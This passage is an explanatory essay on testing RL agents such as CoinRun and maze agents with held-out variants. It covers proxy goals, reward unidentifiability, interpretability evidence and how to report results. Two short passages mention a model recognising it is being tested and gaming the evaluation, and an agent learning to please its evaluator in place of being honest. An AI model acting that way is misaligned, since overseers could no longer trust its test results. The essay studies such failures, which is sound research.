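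Publishing a variant lets later models train on it. The GSM-Symbolic templates and questions had been public for more than a year when the 2026 retest used them, so the newer models may have trained on them. Filling a public template with new numbers protects against memorized answers but not against a memorized method, so the resulting questions are closer to new levels from the training generator than to a held-out variant. Withholding the questions, however, prevents outsiders from checking them. Nobody outside Apple, for example, could check whether the irrelevant clauses it added to its questions were ambiguous. One compromise is to publish the procedure and some examples, keep the scored questions private, and have an independent auditor check them.

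A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. *Eval Hacking*, another LessWrong post, treats this ability as necessary for gaming an evaluation on purpose.

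## Does passing show that the intended goal was learned?

Passing does not by itself show that the agent learned the intended goal. It is evidence against every proxy goal that would have made the agent fail that variant, but not against those that would also have made it pass. How much the remaining proxies matter depends on how likely training was to produce them and on where people will use the agent.

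### What a pass rules out

If a CoinRun agent still collects the coin on nearly every level after the tester moves it, the tester can interpret the result by listing the goals the agent might have and whether an agent with each goal would have passed. The table does this for the moved coin and for two other variants, in which a decoy object lies closer to the start than the coin and touching the decoy ends the episode.

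| Goal | Coin moved | Coin moved, yellow gem as decoy | Coin moved, grey gem as decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reach the right-hand end | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Touch any small yellow object | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Touch any small object that keeps still | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Collect the coin, except on a background that no test used | Pass | Pass | Pass |

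Passing the first variant removes one row, and passing all three removes three. The last row survives, and a longer table would not get rid of all such rows. Let $T$ be the set of levels that the tester has tried, $R$ the intended reward and $\tilde{R}$ any other reward. Then define

$$R'(\theta) = \begin{cases} R(\theta) & \text{if } \theta \in T \\ \tilde{R}(\theta) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

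An agent that can tell levels apart and pursues $R'$ passes every test but does something other than the intended task on every level outside $T$. Adding levels makes $T$ larger, but some such $R'$ exists as long as $T$ leaves any level out.

Most goals of this kind are contrived. Nobody expects training to produce an agent that stops pursuing coins on one particular background. But the test results are compatible with that goal, so only this expectation about training rules it out. Touching any small yellow object is a much more natural goal, and after the first variant it fits the evidence as well as collecting the coin does.

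*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it. It also shows that an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict what the evaluator will approve instead of learning to be honest, even if the evaluator was right every time during training. A variant can distinguish these two goals only if it includes cases that the evaluator gets wrong, and the tester then needs another way of knowing the truth.

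### Working back from behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an agent's observed behaviour optimal. A tester who infers an agent's goal from its choices is doing this informally, so the method's known limits are relevant here.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why behaviour may not determine the reward. One is representational. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. No experiment can tell the two sets apart, but this doesn't matter because they describe the same preferences on different scales.

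If an agent gets the same reward in every state, all behaviour is optimal for it, so it might by chance act exactly like an agent whose goal is the coin. Amin and Singh exclude this case and try to identify rewards only for agents whose reward differs between states.

The other reason is experimental, and it is the one that matters for held-out variants. In their example, an agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may value only $x$. It may also get a smaller reward at another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ whenever that costs no extra steps. The two explanations agree in the original maze, so the experimenter has to move the walls. In one of the new mazes, the agent goes to $y$ when it is 4 steps away and $x$ is 11 steps away. If the agent stays where it arrives and discounts reward by $\gamma$ per step, this choice implies

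$$\gamma^4 R(y) \ge \gamma^{11} R(x), \quad \text{so} \quad R(y) \ge \gamma^{7} R(x).$$

With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value used in the simulations, $y$ must be worth at least 21% as much as $x$. Each new maze adds another such inequality, which excludes some reward functions.

Amin and Singh also prove that an experimenter with unlimited control over the environment needs only a small number of experiments. The experimenter first pairs up the states and has the agent choose one from each pair in a single experiment. This halves the list of candidates, and the experimenter repeats it until only the best state is left. The same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best otherwise. The value of $\alpha$ at which the agent switches gives the reward of that state.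 With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, each of the three stages takes about 7 experiments, or 21 in all.

That result is compatible with the claim that no list of variants singles out one goal, because it rests on assumptions that trained networks break. It assumes that the agent acts optimally, has one fixed reward function over a known set of states, and shows the experimenter what it would do in each of them. It also assumes that the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied was influenced by the straight-line distance to the cheese even after they accounted for the number of steps, and a fixed reward for the cheese and another for the corner would not easily produce that influence.

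A tester with a level generator is closer to what Amin and Singh call the restricted setting, in which the experimenter can choose only from a given set of environments. Even trying them all can't rule out reward functions that still fit the agent's behaviour. They simulated this setting with mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the experimenter could only build walls. The best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. Choosing a series of mazes, each meant to exclude as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, worked well.

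Some of the remaining ambiguity may be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a condition for this. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ the result that someone wants to know. The data are sufficient if

$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2) \quad \text{for all } R_1, R_2.$$

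For a held-out test, $f$ is the agent's behaviour on the tested levels and $g$ is its behaviour in use. If the agent will only play CoinRun levels in which the coin is the only small yellow object, the tester does not need to know whether it learned to seek coins or small yellow objects.

### A false pass

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, many agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a green line over a yellow gem. A designer who wanted agents to seek lines would have mistaken this for success. The evidence suggests the agents had instead learned to find the line through the image's green colour channel, where green and yellow lines look identical.

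| Choice | Agent that seeks lines | Agent that looks for the line in the green grid only |
|---|---|---|
| Green line or yellow gem | Green line | Green line |
| Red line or yellow gem | Red line | Yellow gem |

The colour explanation accounts for only part of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it chose a line in both rows. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned the shape, with green as a secondary preference. Passing on the green line could therefore be a false pass for one agent and a true pass for another trained the same way.

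Someone thinking in terms of colour and shape would have had no reason to run the second test after the first, because the only proxy on their list would have been "yellow things". The proxy that caused the problem depended on how images are passed to the network, which a person can't see by looking at the screen.

### When only behaviour in use matters

One reply is that a developer does not need to know an agent's goal, only how it behaves in deployment, so the variants should cover the deployment conditions. Two agents that behave identically under those conditions are equally good, whatever each would do elsewhere. This is a practical version of the condition from Skalse and colleagues, and it is sound when the deployment conditions are fixed and known.

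It also gives a guarantee that needs no list of goals. Suppose the agent succeeds on a share $s$ of levels of the tested kinds, and a share $u$ of the levels in deployment are of other kinds. Its overall success rate must then lie in the range

$$(1-u)s \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; (1-u)s + u.$$

With $s = 99\%$ and $u = 5\%$, the range is 94% to 99%. With $u = 50\%$, it is 49.5% to 99.5%, which gives almost no information.

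The main objection is that $u$ is usually unknown and can change, even as a result of the agent's own success. In the DeepMind team's world of apples, shields and monsters, agents survived long enough to destroy all the monsters, and their preference for shields then became harmful. A tester who had sampled only the early part of deployment would have missed this. The regret theorems described earlier also cover only the levels that the search could reach.

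Skalse and colleagues show that little may carry over when the environment's rules change. Suppose an action leads to platform A or platform B with equal probability. One agent gets a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, while another gets 100 for A and −99 for B.

| Chance of reaching A | Average reward, agent with 1 and 0 | Average reward, agent with 100 and −99 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (as tested) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
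| 40% (in deployment) | 0.4 | −19.4 |

In the tested environment, the two agents value the action equally and behave identically. After a small change in the odds, the second agent would strongly prefer to avoid the action. More generally, the theorem covers any actions whose dynamics differ between the two environments. For any values one chooses for these actions in the new environment, some reward function produces those values and still fits the original data perfectly. The theorem applies when the reward may depend on where an action leads and the data contain no information beyond the agent's action values.

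Like the earlier theorem about rare levels, this result shows that a bad case exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. A reward of 100 and −99 is no more natural than an aversion to one background. Skalse and colleagues also point out that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the reward that a learning algorithm infers in the new one depends mostly on the algorithm's own biases. This point is more relevant to a coin in a new place, because levels with the coin in the middle contain situations that the original CoinRun generator never produces.

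To cover the deployment conditions, a tester also has to decide which conditions count as different. A game screen can differ in countless ways, and a tester can vary only a few of them. Testers usually choose changes that might distinguish an agent pursuing the intended goal from one pursuing a proxy. So this approach reduces the need to name goals when interpreting the results, but the tester still has to think about them when designing the variants.

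### When the likely proxies have failed

Another reply is that some proxies will always fit the results, but most are too unlikely to matter. If training was likely to produce either the intended goal or one of a few obvious proxies, and results on a variant rule out those proxies, the intended goal becomes the best explanation of the agent's behavior. Bayes' rule, applied earlier to two goals, also works for more than two.

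Two testers who started with different expectations could see the same agent pass the same variant on so many levels that running to the right can no longer explain the result.

| Goal | Tester A, before | Tester A, after | Tester B, before | Tester B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin | 30% | 60% | 30% | 91% |
| Reach the right-hand end | 50% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Some proxy that would also pass | 20% | 40% | 3% | 9% |

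Tester B can take the pass as strong evidence that the agent learned the intended goal, but tester A is left with a 40% chance that it learned a wrong one. Testing on more levels of the same variant would not help, since the agent should succeed on them under either remaining explanation. The numbers are invented, but the testers differ only because they had different prior beliefs about the proxies that the variant could not rule out.

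This argument is reasonable, and nearly every practical conclusion about an agent's goal relies on something like it. But Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say where the starting probabilities come from. Their advice that proxies tend to be simple or frequently rewarded helps to list possible proxies, but not to assign probabilities to them. Experience so far also suggests caution. They were surprised that the maze agent kept using location when location had become unreliable. The apparent preference for colour over shape in their maze seems to depend at least partly on which of the three colour grids each agent happened to rely on, and this can change between training runs.

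*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a stronger objection, that even a preference for simple explanations cannot distinguish an agent's true reward function from others that would lead to very bad decisions. The quoted result applies when both the reward function and the agent's method of planning must be inferred from its behaviour. For example, an agent that perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like one that perfectly minimises its negative, and neither description is obviously much more complicated than the other.

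A tester of trained agents is in a somewhat better position than this suggests, because the tester knows the reward, levels and algorithm used in training and can train more agents in the same way. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tries to predict which goals agents learn from this kind of information, and its agents' choices between objects were largely predictable. Results like these could eventually replace guesses with measured frequencies, but for now they come from small grid worlds. Even with measured frequencies, an experimenter can count only the goals that some variant separates. A thousand agents that find a line through the green grid would be counted as preferring lines unless someone tested them with a red line.

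### Looking inside the network

If behaviour leaves several goals open, perhaps the network itself can settle the matter. Researchers have tried this on both CoinRun and the maze.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a CoinRun agent for about two billion time steps and looked for the parts of its network that respond to particular objects. Most of the features they could interpret were in the third of the five convolutional layers, including features for coins, buzzsaws, enemies and long walls facing left. They calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate of success. Coins generally raised it. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised the estimate from 95% to 98% for a single time step because it looked like a coin.

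They checked their interpretation by editing the network. Over 10,000 levels, removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% and barely affected the agent's other abilities. This is good evidence that the feature does what they thought. But the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were invisible, so the edit produced only about 40% of the effect of hiding them completely. The network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

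Koch, Langosco and others later ran the network that Hilton's team had published on levels with moved coins. It ignored the coins and ran to the right, as their own agent did, although a reader of the earlier results could easily have predicted that it would go for the coin. The comparison is imperfect because Hilton's team had trained on the original CoinRun, while the moved-coin levels came from Procgen's slightly different version.

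Hilton and colleagues had already explained why in a warning about their method. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network that must raise its estimate by 2 points there can split that increase between them in many ways. The first two rows of the table are their example, and the third is another split that fits equally well.

| Credit for coin and wall | Ordinary end of level | Coin in mid-level, no wall | End wall, no coin |
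|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 and −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 and 2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

On ordinary levels, all three networks give the same estimates. The critic in Langosco's own agent behaved roughly like the network in the last row. The calculation concerns the critic, but the actor chooses the moves, and the permeable-wall test showed that the two can learn different goals.

When Koch, Langosco and others applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate, and several features responded to coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The researchers found these results hard to interpret. The results were still more informative about the agent's goal than the analysis of ordinary levels, but getting them required building the variant first.

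Mini and colleagues already knew from the variant that their maze agent sometimes went for the cheese and sometimes for the top right corner, and they wanted to find out how the network represented the cheese. About halfway through, the network has turned the image into 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. They looked at these grids for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 that follow the cheese's position.

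To test whether the network uses those 11 grids, researchers replaced their contents with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The grids therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else. Changing a single number in one grid was often enough to send the mouse to a different part of the maze.

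The control was incomplete. Mini and colleagues measured how readily the mouse would walk straight to a chosen square, on a scale where 1 means it is certain to take every step of the path. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing one grid scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, which suggests the network has other cheese-seeking parts that they did not find.

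They also found that they could weaken the mouse's tendency to go to the cheese by subtracting the change that the cheese causes in the network's activations, but adding that change did not strengthen the tendency. Adding a similar change for the corner drew the mouse there, while subtracting it had no effect. This is stronger evidence of two separate tendencies than the mouse's paths alone could provide.

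The work on the network's internals did not predict the agent's choices on new levels, however. The statistical model that was right 82.4% of the time used distances measured in the maze and no information from inside the network. Mini and colleagues fitted it on mazes with the cheese away from its training area and tested it on other mazes of the same kind, so the data for the prediction came from the variant. Distances alone did well because the behaviour was regular, and the work on the internals explains part of that regularity.

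The LessWrong post *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* begins follow-up work on an agent with several goals in a fixed order. In the Procgen game Heist, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key in turn before it can reach a gem. Its network has 5 convolutional layers instead of 15. The post describes repeating such findings in other games and network designs as the most critical next step.

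Some policies are easier to read, such as the decision trees in the lava case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*. The study also reports a readable tree that solves the levels with a random goal and lava. Someone who reads such a tree can predict a failure before any test, but only if a tree small enough to read can handle the task.

The main objection to relying on a network's internals is that a search finds only what the searcher knows to look for. The 11 grids came from a search for cheese. Failing to find a part of the network that responds to yellow objects in general would be weak evidence that none exists, because both teams missed some of the parts they were looking for. Internal evidence is most useful for suggesting proxies that nobody had listed, such as a wall or a colour grid, which the tester can then try to separate from the intended goal with a new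 variant.

### What a failure can mean

An agent can fail for three different reasons, and only one of them is a wrong goal. Failures are therefore harder to interpret than they seem, even though one clear counterexample refutes "this agent always pursues the coin".

A tester can usually tell a proxy goal from a capability failure by watching the agent, or by scoring it on ordinary levels and on the proxy goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did. Even a clear case of a proxy goal shows that the agent didn't learn the intended goal, but not which goal it did learn. A capability failure may do as much harm in use, but it doesn't show what the agent was trying to reach.

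The remaining possibility is that nobody had specified the right answer, as with the yellow gem and the red line. A tester who decides after seeing the result that the goal was shape will count the agent's preference as a failure, but could just as easily have chosen colour and counted it as a pass.

Before running the variant, testers should write down what the agent should do and why someone who knew only the task description would agree. If two people who know the task disagree about what the agent should do, the variant can still measure the agent's preference, but not whether that preference is the right one.

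### Wording the result

After a pass, a report should describe the behaviour, give the goal-blind baseline, and name the proxies that the result counts against and those that it leaves open. With invented numbers, it might read:

> We tested one agent on 1,000 new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. It collected the coin on 88% of them, compared with 56% when we made the coin invisible. This is evidence against "move right" and "reach the end wall" as its main goal. We did not test whether it can tell the coin from other small yellow objects, or how it behaves when the coin starts off the screen.

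Passing the test does not establish that the agent learned to collect the coin. The tester can accurately report that "the agent's behaviour is consistent with seeking the coin on the levels we tested", but this is useful only alongside a list of the other goals that fit the same behaviour. If the tester's conclusion depends on those other goals being unlikely, the tester should say so and explain why, so that a reader who disagrees can reach a different conclusion. If the conclusion concerns deployment, the tester should also describe the expected conditions and mention any that no variant covered.

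A failure that comes from a wrong goal justifies a firmer statement about what the agent does not do, and a cautious one about what it pursues instead:

> The agent finishes 97% of ordinary levels. On 1,000 levels with a moved coin, it collected the coin on 53%, reached the right-hand end without it on 41%, and died or got stuck on 6%. It collected the coin about as often when we made the coin invisible. It does not reliably pursue the coin when the coin is away from the end. This variant does not show whether the agent is moving right or heading for the wall.

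If most of the failures are deaths or stalls, the second-to-last sentence should instead be "The agent could not play these levels well enough for us to tell what it was pursuing." If nobody decided in advance which choice was right, the report should state what the agent chose and how often, as in "the agent went to the yellow gem rather than the red line on 89% of levels", without using the word "failure".
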